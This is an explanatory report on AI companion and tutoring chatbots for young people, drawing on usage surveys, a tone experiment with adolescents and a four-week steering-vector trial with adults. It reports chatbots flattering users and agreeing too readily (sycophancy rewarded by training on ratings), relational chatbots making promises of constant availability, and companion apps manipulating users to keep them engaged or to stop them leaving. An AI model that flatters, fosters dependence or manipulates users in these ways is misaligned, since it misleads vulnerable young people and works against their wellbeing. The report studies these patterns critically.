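# AI Companion and Tutoring Chatbots for Young People: How Design Affects Dependence and Learning

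## What these chatbots are, who uses them, and what dependence means

An AI chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language, by text or voice. Children and teenagers use chatbots for homework, advice and sometimes just company, often within one app. Researchers worry that children may come to need a chatbot for comfort, and that students may learn less if they use it instead of thinking through the work themselves. Both risks depend partly on how companies design the chatbots.

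### From language model to companion or tutor

Modern chatbots are built on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train a model in two broad stages. First, they run an enormous quantity of text through it and adjust billions of internal numbers until its predictions are good. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it has no consistent style and does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, which makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. Politeness and the refusal of dangerous requests mostly come from this second stage. Some of the flattery does too, because people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, and training on those ratings can produce a model that agrees too readily, a fault known as sycophancy.

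A company can build a chatbot for young people from an existing model instead of training one from scratch. It does this with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the app places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. A companion app's prompt might tell the model to play Maya, who is 17, likes horror films, is fond of the user and never steps out of character. A tutoring app's prompt could tell the same model to play a patient maths teacher who asks one question at a time and never writes out the full solution. Models follow such instructions fairly well, though a determined user can sometimes get a model to ignore them.

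A language model does not retain past conversations by itself, so the app has to add memory separately. If a chatbot asks on Tuesday how Monday's exam went, the app has saved a note or the old messages and inserted them into the text the model processes before it answers. A companion app might store that a user quarreled with a best friend, and a tutoring app might store that a student mixes up grams and moles. The rest of the product is ordinary software around the model: a name and a face, a voice, notifications, filters that block some topics, a screen with a helpline number, and any age check or time limit the company has added.

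In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, described using chatbots to make himself practice test questions. Before a chemistry test he was scared of failing, he also kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. Maya's prompt would steer the reply towards affection and reassurance, while the maths teacher's prompt, rewritten for chemistry, would steer it towards a practice problem on moles. ChatGPT has neither prompt and can offer some reassurance and some practice.

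The labels for these products describe use as much as design. Companies build general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for many tasks, and some people also use them for companionship. A companion chatbot, such as Character.AI or Replika, is one designed or used for ongoing friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. A tutoring chatbot is one set up to help a student learn, whether it gives answers or guides the student towards them. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), a synthesis of expert consultations and workshops, analyses behaviour instead of product types because a general chatbot "can become a companion in private".

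### How many young people use them, and for what

About two-thirds of young Americans have used a chatbot. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 people aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025, 64 percent said they used a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai" (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026). Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that advises families on media and technology, surveyed 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 and found that 65 percent had used a chatbot or companion in their free time. Use starts well below 13, the official minimum age for the most popular chatbots. In the age breakdown in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), the share is 36 percent at age 9, 55 percent at 11 and 73 percent at 13.

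Some of the higher totals reported elsewhere count more than chatbots. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a separate survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, found that 86 percent used "any type of AI", but that includes the summaries Google puts above its search results. The figure for chatbots alone is 67 percent. There is less evidence from outside the United States. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a British survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 in which 64 percent had used a chatbot. In Brazil, 46 percent of teenagers use one every day, according to the Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026), compared with about three in ten American teenagers in the Pew survey.

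Homework is among the most common uses. In the Pew survey, 54 percent of all teenagers had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork, and 43 percent had used one to help solve a maths problem. Ten percent of teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21 percent did some of it and 23 percent did a little. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) put the share using AI for schoolwork at 70 percent by August 2026. Part of the difference may be real growth, and part may be that "AI" is a broader term than "chatbot". A more serious problem is that "help with schoolwork" covers both students who ask for a hint and students who paste in the question and copy out the essay. The August survey tried to separate these uses, and classed nearly two-thirds of the teenagers who use AI for schoolwork as using it in ways that offload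 critical thinking.

Figures for emotional advice vary much more because the survey questions differ more. Pew asked chatbot users whether they had ever used one to "get emotional support or advice", and those who said yes made up 12 percent of all teenagers. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) asked 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever sought a chatbot's advice about their mental health, described in the question as advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of the respondents, 19.2 percent said yes, and 63.3 percent of those had told nobody. "Stressed" is broad enough that Sharda's question about his chemistry test would probably count. The sample also includes adults aged 18 to 21, whose rate was 24.1 percent. Given their share of the weighted sample, that implies a rate of about 16 percent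 among those aged 12 to 17.

The same team had published a figure of 13.1 percent a few months before, and the newer paper describes an increase of almost half in a year, but the two surveys are not closely comparable. The earlier figure comes from *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), whose survey ran in February and March 2025, only about nine months before the second. Its question mentioned feeling sad, angry or nervous but left out stress. Children aged 12 to 14, who use chatbots this way least, made up 30 percent of its weighted sample, compared with 20 percent in the second survey. Use has very likely grown, but these two surveys can't establish by how much.

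The figure was higher still in the March 2026 Common Sense Media survey, where 37 percent of the children who use any AI had used it for "discussing your feelings or personal problems", or roughly a third of all those surveyed. Many had done so rarely, and only 13 percent of AI users did so at least weekly. When the researchers asked all the children whom they would go to first with such problems, 56 percent chose a trusted adult, 32 percent a friend and 5 percent a chatbot. For schoolwork, 23 percent would try a chatbot first.

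The word "companion" causes the most trouble. The most widely quoted statistic in the field is that 72 percent of American teenagers have used AI companions. It comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, conducted in April and May 2025. The survey described companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". It named Character.AI and Replika, then added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count. Respondents were told to leave out homework helpers, but 72 percent is more than the share of teenagers who told Pew half a year later that they used a chatbot of any kind, so some respondents had probably counted ordinary assistants.

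In Robb and Mann's survey, a third of teenagers used companions for some kind of social interaction or relationship. That third includes the 18 percent who practised conversation. Twelve percent used companions for emotional or mental health support, 9 percent as a friend or best friend, and 8 percent for romantic or flirtatious exchanges. Of all respondents, 46 percent described companions as a tool or program. Pew also found that 12 percent used chatbots for emotional support, and 16 percent had used one for casual conversation. A survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found a much higher rate. NPR reported that nearly two-thirds of its 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 used chatbots for homework and also for company or at times of stress, loneliness, anxiety or overload. That second group of uses could include both a teenager with an AI boyfriend and one who wanted help ordering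 a long list of tasks. For American teenagers in 2025, about one in eight using a chatbot for emotional support and about one in ten treating one as a friend are better guides than the 72 percent figure.

Wide use of AI does not imply strong attachment to it. In the October 2026 survey, only 11 percent of teenage users and 15 percent of users aged 9 to 12 said they enjoyed AI "a lot". The gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other screen medium in the study. When asked for the one platform they could not live without, 4 percent picked ChatGPT.

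### Dependence, frequent use and reliance

Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort or company, with distress when it is unavailable or trouble cutting down. A student at Berkeley told Levine, in *How AI Chatbots Can Affect Teen Mental Health*, that she had heard of people her age who could not fall asleep without a whole conversation with ChatGPT. They would fit this definition if they lie awake when the service is down. Learning dependence means performing worse without the chatbot because it did the work the student would have learned from. A student can have it without liking the chatbot, and may not notice it before taking an exam without the chatbot, because the homework gets good marks.

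Using a chatbot often is not the same as depending on it. A girl who checks her French verbs with one every evening, but would do just as well on the test without it, is not dependent. A student who uses one only twice a month, for algebra, may be dependent if they never learn algebra as a result. Reliance on a useful tool can also be healthy. People rely on dictionaries and calendars and are annoyed to lose them. Reliance becomes a problem when the tool replaces a skill the person needed to learn or people they needed to talk to. Deciding when that has happened is partly a judgement about what a child should be able to do alone, which changes with age.

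Surveys measure these distinctions only roughly. In March 2026 Common Sense Media asked children who used AI three questions about dependency. One in five said a month without it would be very or somewhat hard, as did 42 percent of daily users. Of those who used it for homework, 16 percent agreed that homework was difficult to start or complete without it. Eleven percent agreed that AI sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do, compared with 25 percent of those who had discussed their feelings with it. Altogether, 29 percent gave at least one of these answers.

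That is a reason to look more closely, but it does not measure how many children are dependent. The question about a month without AI also picks up healthy reliance, since a month without a calculator would be hard too. The homework question measures how a child feels about starting work, but learning dependence shows up only in what the student can do on a later test without a chatbot. Feeling understood is closer to attachment than to need. Even among daily users, 48 percent gave none of the three answers, which is fair evidence that frequent use does not always mean dependence.

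### Why adolescence may matter

Neugnot-Cerioli's summary of the developmental research explains that the brain systems that respond to reward and emotion mature earlier than the prefrontal systems that support impulse control and long-term planning. Teenagers can reason well in calm conditions but still take more risks when peers are watching or a reward is close. In the same years, they turn from their parents towards their peers, become more sensitive to social feedback, and work out who they are largely by comparing themselves with others their age.

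A chatbot that always answers and seldom objects could affect teenagers in a way it would not affect a 40-year-old. Teenagers find out that they have misjudged somebody through unpleasant experiences such as embarrassment, disagreement and making up after a quarrel. The psychologist Thao Ha and her co-authors at Arizona State University, two of them high school students, use the term "relational displacement" for replacing such conversations with chatbot ones. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* reports that they also fear young users will come to expect the same constant validation from friends and partners.

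This argument so far rests on research into adolescence in general, and there are hardly any long-term studies of teenagers using chatbots. A teenager who responds strongly to feedback may also gain more than an adult from well-designed practice and encouragement. Ha's group accepts that chatbots can offer information and guidance to teenagers who have little else, such as those in rural areas or without access to counselling.

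### Terms for reading the studies

Most surveys find correlations, meaning that two things rise and fall together. NPR reported that students in the JED survey who turn to AI in distress tend to have poorer mental health, but JED's head of research, Kayla Anderson, cautioned that the data cannot show which leads to the other. Something else, such as trouble at home, might also cause both.

A randomised trial avoids this problem. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use a chatbot, such as a tutoring chatbot, and others to a control group that gets an ordinary lesson, a different chatbot or nothing. With enough participants, the groups should otherwise be alike, so the chatbot probably caused any later difference between them.

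Studies use different tests and scales, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 3 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 3-point gain would move a student from the middle of the group to ahead of about 58 percent of it.

An intention-to-treat analysis compares groups as the researchers assigned them, whether or not participants used the product they were given. Suppose half the students who receive a tutoring chatbot never open it. Comparing only the other half with the control group would mistake the effect of those students' keenness for an effect of the chatbot. Including everyone avoids that error but makes the measured effect smaller. If the chatbot raises its users' scores by 0.2 standard deviations and does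 nothing for the rest, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.1. The smaller number is usually the relevant one for a school deciding whether to buy the chatbot, because some of its students won't open it either.

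## How a chatbot's tone creates closeness

Tone is one of the easiest things to change in a chatbot. A few lines in the system prompt determine whether the same model tells a lonely 13-year-old that it cares about them or that it has no feelings. Two experiments give fairly direct evidence of how this choice affects people. In one, American children aged 11 to 15 read sample conversations, and in the other, British adults talked to a chatbot for four weeks.

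### Why people attribute minds to chatbots

Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that is not human. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed that people do this more when what they know about humans comes easily to mind and seems to fit the thing in front of them, when they need to understand or predict what it will do, and when they lack the company they want.

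People readily draw on what they know about humans when they talk to a chatbot, since until recently only humans could hold a conversation. According to *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, that knowledge starts with people's own experience of being human. A child who reads "I hate that happened to you" knows what they would have to feel to write that sentence, and can easily assume the chatbot feels the same.

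Users don't need to believe a chatbot is conscious to feel close to it. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes, then asked what had made it feel human or not. About a third mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24 percent whether it understood their point of view, and 23 percent how fast it replied. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness or warmth.

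In a further experiment with 2,400 people in six countries, the researchers made some versions of the chatbot more sociable by having them show more empathy, ask more follow-up questions and match the user's style. They gave other versions a human name, emoji, informal language and uneven response times. Each set of changes alone raised ratings of human-likeness by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the two together raised them by 0.39. A design that increased trust and engagement in one country could reduce them in another.

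Researchers agree less about the role of loneliness. In *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction*, Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008) found that lonelier people saw more humanity in gadgets, and that making people feel lonely had a similar effect. In *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016) also found the link with loneliness among 178 people, but attachment anxiety, an intense wish for closeness combined with a fear of abandonment, was a better predictor. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) repeated the loneliness study with 885 Americans and found little or no support for the link, as they report in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*. Chambers (2024) calls this a non-replication in an editor's assessment of the work, *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive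 link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*.

Those studies mostly concerned gadgets and pets, which can't hold a conversation. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports a three-week trial with 183 adults. People with a stronger desire for company, support or someone to talk to attributed more human qualities to Replika. Wanting company therefore seems to predict this tendency more reliably than loneliness does, though this finding is also a correlation.

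The evidence on children comes mainly from surveys. Neugnot-Cerioli's *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* cites one by the British organisation Internet Matters, in which 35 percent of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI chatbot felt like talking to a friend. The share was 50 percent among children with special educational needs or a health condition that requires professional help. This gap is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it, because those children differ from others in many ways besides how much company they want.

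### Two conversations about a group project

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested tone on adolescents. They recruited 284 American parent-child pairs online, with children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two conversations, in random order, in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot uses a relational style, expressing feelings, affection and commitment. In the other, it uses a transparent style, in which it is supportive but keeps to an informational tone and says it has no feelings. The researchers generated both conversations with GPT-4.5 and matched their length (175 and 179 words). Both chatbots encourage the student to tell the group how being ignored felt.

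The relational chatbot's first reply begins, "Oh no, that must've really hurt!" The transparent chatbot first calls the situation challenging, then adds, "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting." When the student says that the others don't seem to care, the relational chatbot answers, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The transparent chatbot makes no such promise, and its closest equivalent is "Many students feel similarly in these situations."

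After each conversation, the children rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. By convention, researchers call a gap significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time.

| Adolescents' rating (1 to 5) | Relational | Transparent | Gap | Significant in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 | Yes |
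| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 | No |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 | Yes |

The effect on closeness is the clearest, at more than half a standard deviation. Kim and colleagues found no significant gap in helpfulness, and conclude that the relational style changes how adolescents feel about a chatbot but not how useful they find it. That conclusion is doubtful, because the helpfulness gap is larger than the trust gap, which was significant. The main test also adjusts for characteristics such as age and gender, and its results depend heavily on the adjustment. The researchers ran seven more versions, each adjusting for something different, such as how often the child used ChatGPT or whether they had an anxiety diagnosis, and the helpfulness gap was significant in four of them. It would also be significant in a plain comparison of the two averages,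 given the number of children and the spread of scores. The children probably did find the relational chatbot somewhat more helpful.

The researchers then asked the adolescents which chatbot they would choose to talk to in real life, and asked the parents which one they would choose for their child. Among the adolescents, 66.8 percent chose the relational style, 13.8 percent chose the transparent style, and 19.4 percent thought both equally good. The parents' figures were 53.4, 28.8 and 17.8 percent. These percentages exclude anyone who was unsure or wanted neither chatbot. With those adolescents included, about 60 percent chose the relational style. Twenty-seven adolescents wanted neither chatbot, compared with about 35 who chose the transparent one.

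Parents were more cautious than their children, but the wording of the question may have exaggerated the difference. The children chose between "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B", while the parents' form also described them as "the friendly 'best-friend' chatbot" and "the honest 'helper' chatbot". Some parents may have been responding to the word "honest" as much as to the conversation they had read. Even so, more than half of the parents who stated a preference or liked both wanted the best-friend chatbot for their child. In their written comments, parents favoured it especially for young people who felt lonely, socially anxious or judged by their peers.

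On scales with a reference average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, parents of children who chose the relational chatbot rated their family relationships at 46.6, compared with 51.9 for those who chose the transparent chatbot. The children who chose the relational chatbot also reported more stress (55.8 against 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9). Their friendships were weaker than those of children who liked both chatbots equally. Depression did not clearly differ, and the differences in social isolation were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

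Kim and colleagues describe the relational style as especially appealing to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. That description seems too strong, because the children who chose this style had about average anxiety scores, while the small group who preferred the transparent chatbot scored lower than most. The researchers measured everything in a single sitting, so they can't tell whether stress draws children to warm chatbots, whether using such chatbots adds to stress, or whether something else, such as parenting, affects both.

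Nobody in the experiment talked to a chatbot, which is its largest limitation. The children read conversations of only ten or twelve short messages about another student's bad day and answered a single question about closeness after each one. The researchers did not measure dependence. Reading the two styles one after the other probably also made the contrast seem sharper. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran live chats in which each person used only one version, and their most human-like version gained about half as much in human-likeness as the relational transcript did. This comparison is rough because the participants and the changes in style also differed.

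The two transcripts also differ in more than honesty about feelings. The relational version has a more upset student, more praise and more exclamation marks. The transparent chatbot mentions its lack of feelings only once, and in the same sentence it says that it "knows" something, which is rather human language. The experiment therefore compares two overall ways of speaking, and can't show what would happen if a warm chatbot simply added that it has no feelings.

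### Four weeks with warmer and colder models

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied tone in live conversation over a month, but with adults. They worried that users might talk a chatbot out of its system prompt. In a simulation, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale when users asked them midway to speak like a close friend or act more like a tool. The researchers therefore altered the model's internal workings instead of relying on a prompt.

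A language model turns each small piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers. A steering vector *v* is another list of the same length. At one layer, the researchers replaced the activations *h* with *h + λv*, where the number λ (lambda) sets how much of *v* is added. With two-entry lists *h* = (2, 5) and *v* = (1, −2), for example, λ = 0.5 would give (2.5, 4) and λ = −0.5 would give (1.5, 6). Later layers use the altered numbers, so the change affects everything the model writes, whatever the user asks for.

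The researchers assembled about 16,000 examples, each with one reply that seeks a relationship with the user and one that avoids it. Relationship-seeking replies use humour, personality, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. The researchers then trained *v* so that adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it had the opposite effect. They applied *v* to Llama-3.1-70B, a model anyone can download, at strengths (λ) of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At −1 the model is cold and formal, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at 1 it strongly seeks a relationship. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with λ, and the replies stayed coherent.

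The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters, such as health and relationships, or government policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 adults had a single session and answered questions about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the four-week or single-session group, so comparisons between these groups are less reliable than comparisons between doses.

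The table gives the average difference between the two warm doses and the two cold ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI is | +7.4 |
| How likeable it is | +5.4 |
| How helpful it is | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
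| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.8 |

Nearly 2,000 adults rated their chatbot after every session, and those with warm models rated them no more useful than the other participants rated theirs. This is much better evidence about helpfulness than the children's ratings. Most participants thought of the AI as more of a tool than a friend, but warmth made them see it as noticeably more of a friend.

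More warmth did not always make the chatbot more appealing. Enjoyment and attachment were both highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1. The researchers described this with the curve *aλ + bλ² + cλ³*, where *a* is positive and *b* and *c* are negative. The negative terms subtract little at λ = 0.5, where λ² is 0.25 and λ³ is 0.125, but count in full at λ = 1. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. They suggest that claims of lived experience and heavy displays of emotion go beyond what users expect from a machine.

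They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for the same relationship-seeking. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28, which made it warmer than the unaltered Llama and more than halfway to the dose with the strongest pull. Kim and colleagues compared only two styles, so they could not have detected such a peak. A transcript more effusive than the relational one might have put the children off.

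Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure people take in something, from wanting, the drive to go back to it. The two usually move together, but some people keep wanting drugs or gambling even as they enjoy them less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild form of this. People rated warm models 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth as ratings fell slightly for warm models and rose for cold ones. Over the same month, sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by about two points a week on average, and faster with warm models. The feeling of being understood declined in every group, most quickly with warm models.

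These changes are small on a 100-point scale. Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose a daily routine, and the steeper rise with warm models was barely statistically significant. But participants were assigned to warm models at random, so the overall difference in sadness is an effect of tone, not of who likes warm chatbots.

Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. The pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time unpaid. Forty-four percent said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the others (65.6 against 35.9). The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session, which implies that very roughly 28 percent of the single-session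 group said goodbye.

The goodbyes are less clear as evidence about tone. The share of people who said goodbye peaked with the moderately warm version, but it was also high with the coldest, and on average warm and cold models did not differ. About 16 percent of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the other versions. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness, and some who had spent a month with a cold chatbot may have hoped for a kinder ending.

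The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking for the AI and their wanting, measured by sadness at the end of the week, rose or fell. Both rose in 45 percent of participants and fell in 18 percent. Another 14 percent came to like the AI more but felt less sad. The remaining 23 percent liked it less but felt sadder, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. This pattern was about four percentage points more common with a warm model than with a cold one, or one extra person in every 23. Between a warm model that discussed personal matters and a cold one that discussed politics, the difference was one extra person in every 11. Because the sorting uses only the direction of each trend, someone whose sadness rose by just a point or two could count. The pattern is at most an early warning and falls well short of emotional dependence.

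Warm models showed no lasting benefit that might justify a little attachment. After four weeks, people with warm and cold models had the same emotional health, a combined measure of wellbeing, depression and anxiety, and a difference larger than 0.05 standard deviations was unlikely. Loneliness and social connection did not differ significantly either. Warm models lifted people's mood more just after a conversation, but that advantage faded over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. The personal group ended about the same as the single-session group, while the politics group ended better off, so personal conversations more likely failed to help than caused direct harm.

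Giving the chatbot a memory had no significant effect on enjoyment, helpfulness or psychosocial health, even though participants noticed the difference. They scored its apparent memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it did not. Memory did make people about 3 points more inclined to see the AI as a friend and 4.5 points more inclined to say that AI seems conscious. Kirk and colleagues suggest that warmth creates an illusion of being remembered. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with warm models rated its apparent memory 13 points higher. The memory in this trial consisted of automatic summaries of short, scheduled chats, so a companion app that recalls a year of private conversations could have a different effect.

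It is uncertain how much of this applies to a 14-year-old. The adults were paid to talk to the AI at set times and couldn't keep talking to it late into the night. Teenagers might feel more drawn to the AI because they are sensitive to social feedback, or they might tire of the novelty faster. At the start, however, both adolescents and adults felt closer to the warmer version and liked it more.

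### What training on approval rewards

Developers train chatbots on ratings that mostly come from single answers or short conversations, when warmth is most attractive. In the British trial, a developer who looked only at the first session would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warm models by almost three times. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may explain why chatbots have become so sociable and flattering.

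Excluding ties, about five adolescents chose the relational conversation for each one who chose the transparent conversation. If a company trained a model on these choices, it would push the model firmly toward the relational style. The choices don't show whether a student went back to the group the next day, or whether the conversation went well.

Such training rewards flattery, among other things. In the relational transcript, the chatbot assures the student that "Your ideas matter so much" without having heard any of them. It never questions the student's view that the others don't care. The transparent chatbot also assumes the ideas may be good, but it suggests that groups sometimes overlook valuable ideas unintentionally. An angry student would find that less satisfying to read, but it is probably more useful to know before talking to the group.

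Warmth and agreement seem to go together inside the model as well. The steering vector came from examples of seeking or avoiding a relationship, but when Kirk and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy, the model's average score rose from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at λ = 1.5. Those two values lie outside the range used with participants, but the score rose steadily between them. The result agrees with other research they cite, which found that training a model to be warm and empathetic makes it more sycophantic. A company that makes its chatbot friendlier for teenagers may therefore also make it more agreeable without meaning to, and would have to test for that separately.

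Better measurement would remove some of the pressure. A company could collect ratings after several weeks of use, when the appeal of warmth has partly worn off, or ask users whether an answer was helpful instead of whether they liked it. In the British trial, participants at no point rated warm models as more helpful. Asking about helpfulness would not eliminate flattery, since people can also find agreement helpful, and the children did rate the relational chatbot as more helpful. Some companies already let users choose the tone, but this is a weaker remedy for adolescents because most would pick the warm one.

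### Would a cooler tone put teenagers off?

The strongest reason for keeping chatbots warm is that some teenagers have nobody else to talk to. If a chatbot sounds impersonal, they may close it, and any warmer one they find may have fewer safeguards. The adolescents who preferred the relational style had somewhat weaker family relationships and more stress than those who preferred the transparent style, so a colder default would probably disappoint many of the children who have the most to gain from a sympathetic conversation.

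Disappointing users does not necessarily drive them away, though. The children gave the transparent chatbot 3.8 out of 5 for likeability and 3.6 for trust, and several praised its honesty in their comments. The British adults' comfort with telling a model personal things averaged 68 out of 100, and warmth added only 2.5 points. Those with cold models did not drop out of the trial more often either, but this is weak evidence because the researchers paid participants to stay, an incentive that an unhappy 13-year-old using a free app does not have.

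Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so toning down an effusive companion until it is only pleasantly friendly might make users more attached to it. But the coldest model left some people feeling worse when they said goodbye. If adolescents react as the adults did, the useful range is probably close to an ordinary polite assistant, a little less warm than the typical 2025 model.

A chatbot could also stay sympathetic while dropping certain claims. "That sounds really frustrating" acknowledges a feeling without pretending to share it, while "I'm always here" is a promise that a friend could not keep, and it gives a child a reason to return to the chatbot instead of trying a person. Kim and colleagues propose testing elements such as first-person pronouns and phrases of commitment one at a time. Removing the promises first seems sensible because it keeps the parts of the reply that encourage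 the student to speak to the group.

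## Product features that keep teenagers returning, and how they try to stop

A warm tone makes a chatbot more appealing, but the software around the model also affects whether a teenager returns to it. Companion apps store details about the user, send notifications, offer endless characters and sell upgrades, and many respond to a goodbye by giving the user a reason to stay. Researchers have tested these responses in experiments, but only with adults. Evidence on the other features comes mostly from inspecting the apps and reading users' posts on Reddit, a discussion site where people usually post under invented names.

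### What each feature does

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) inspected five popular companion apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Following a script, they created an account and a character in each app, tried the features, bought and cancelled a subscription, and noted anything that seemed to manipulate the user. They did not measure how the apps' design affected users, and Replika and Nomi officially admit only adults.

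The simplest feature is constant availability. A friend has to sleep and may tire of hearing about the same quarrel, but a chatbot can reply sympathetically at 2 a.m. for as long as the user keeps typing. If the conversation relieves a bad feeling, the user is more likely to open the app when that feeling returns. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, because the reward is the removal of something unpleasant. Turning to a chatbot on one bad night may be harmless and even somewhat helpful. But a teenager who gets relief within seconds every time has little reason to phone somebody, or to wait and learn that the feeling passes by itself.

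Role-play characters add variety. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries by people, not only teenagers, who described their own chatbot use as addictive. In the largest group, 125 entries, users had become absorbed in fictional worlds. In 86 they were mainly attached to a chatbot as a companion, and in 13 they could not stop asking it questions. They attribute all three patterns to how easily users can get exactly what they want from a chatbot. Users can keep role-playing past the point where a novel would end or a human partner would log off, by restarting the story, branching it, or running several chats with versions of the same character.

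Memory lets one conversation build on another and gives the user something to lose by leaving. It did not significantly increase enjoyment in the four-week British trial with adults, but commercial apps feature it more prominently. Replika shows a "diary" of what the character supposedly did while the user was away, and some entries seem to encourage the user to disclose more. Paradot displays a notice that it is creating memories, then shows an offer to upgrade when the user tries to read them.

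Voice and images make a character more vivid. One person in Shen and colleagues' collection built a chatbot version of a celebrity crush and wrote that adding his voice made the situation especially difficult. Replika places its character in an animated room that the user can decorate. None of these studies compared the same character with and without a voice or a face, so the size of any effect is unknown.

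Notifications bring users back after they have put the phone down. Linky sent dozens a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot give users virtual currency for switching notifications on. Replika, Linky and Paradot reward the first visit each day and award relationship levels that unlock features such as greater "intimacy".

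Many chatbots let the user discard a reply and generate another. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the same message can produce a cool answer at first and an affectionate one on the third try. Regenerating replies might become a habit for the same reason playing a slot machine does, because good results come unpredictably. The user also never has to accept an unwelcome answer. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work that proposed varying replies as a possible contributor to addiction but did not measure the link. Control over replies can also protect users. Some Reddit users edit a character's messages to remove sexual advances they did not ask for.

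Companion apps use paid tiers to make money from users' attachment. All five apps sell virtual currency, which makes it harder for users to see how much real money they have spent. Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription offers.

Users' own expectations also shape the relationship. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already used AI companions talked once a week to a generic chatbot. From the third week, they began to see it more like their own companions. A teenager used to a companion app may therefore bring the same expectations to a plain general-purpose chatbot.

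### Replies that make it harder to leave

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In records from three chatbots, users said goodbye in 11.5 to 23.2 percent of conversations, and more often in long ones. A goodbye is therefore a usable signal that an engaged user is about to leave.

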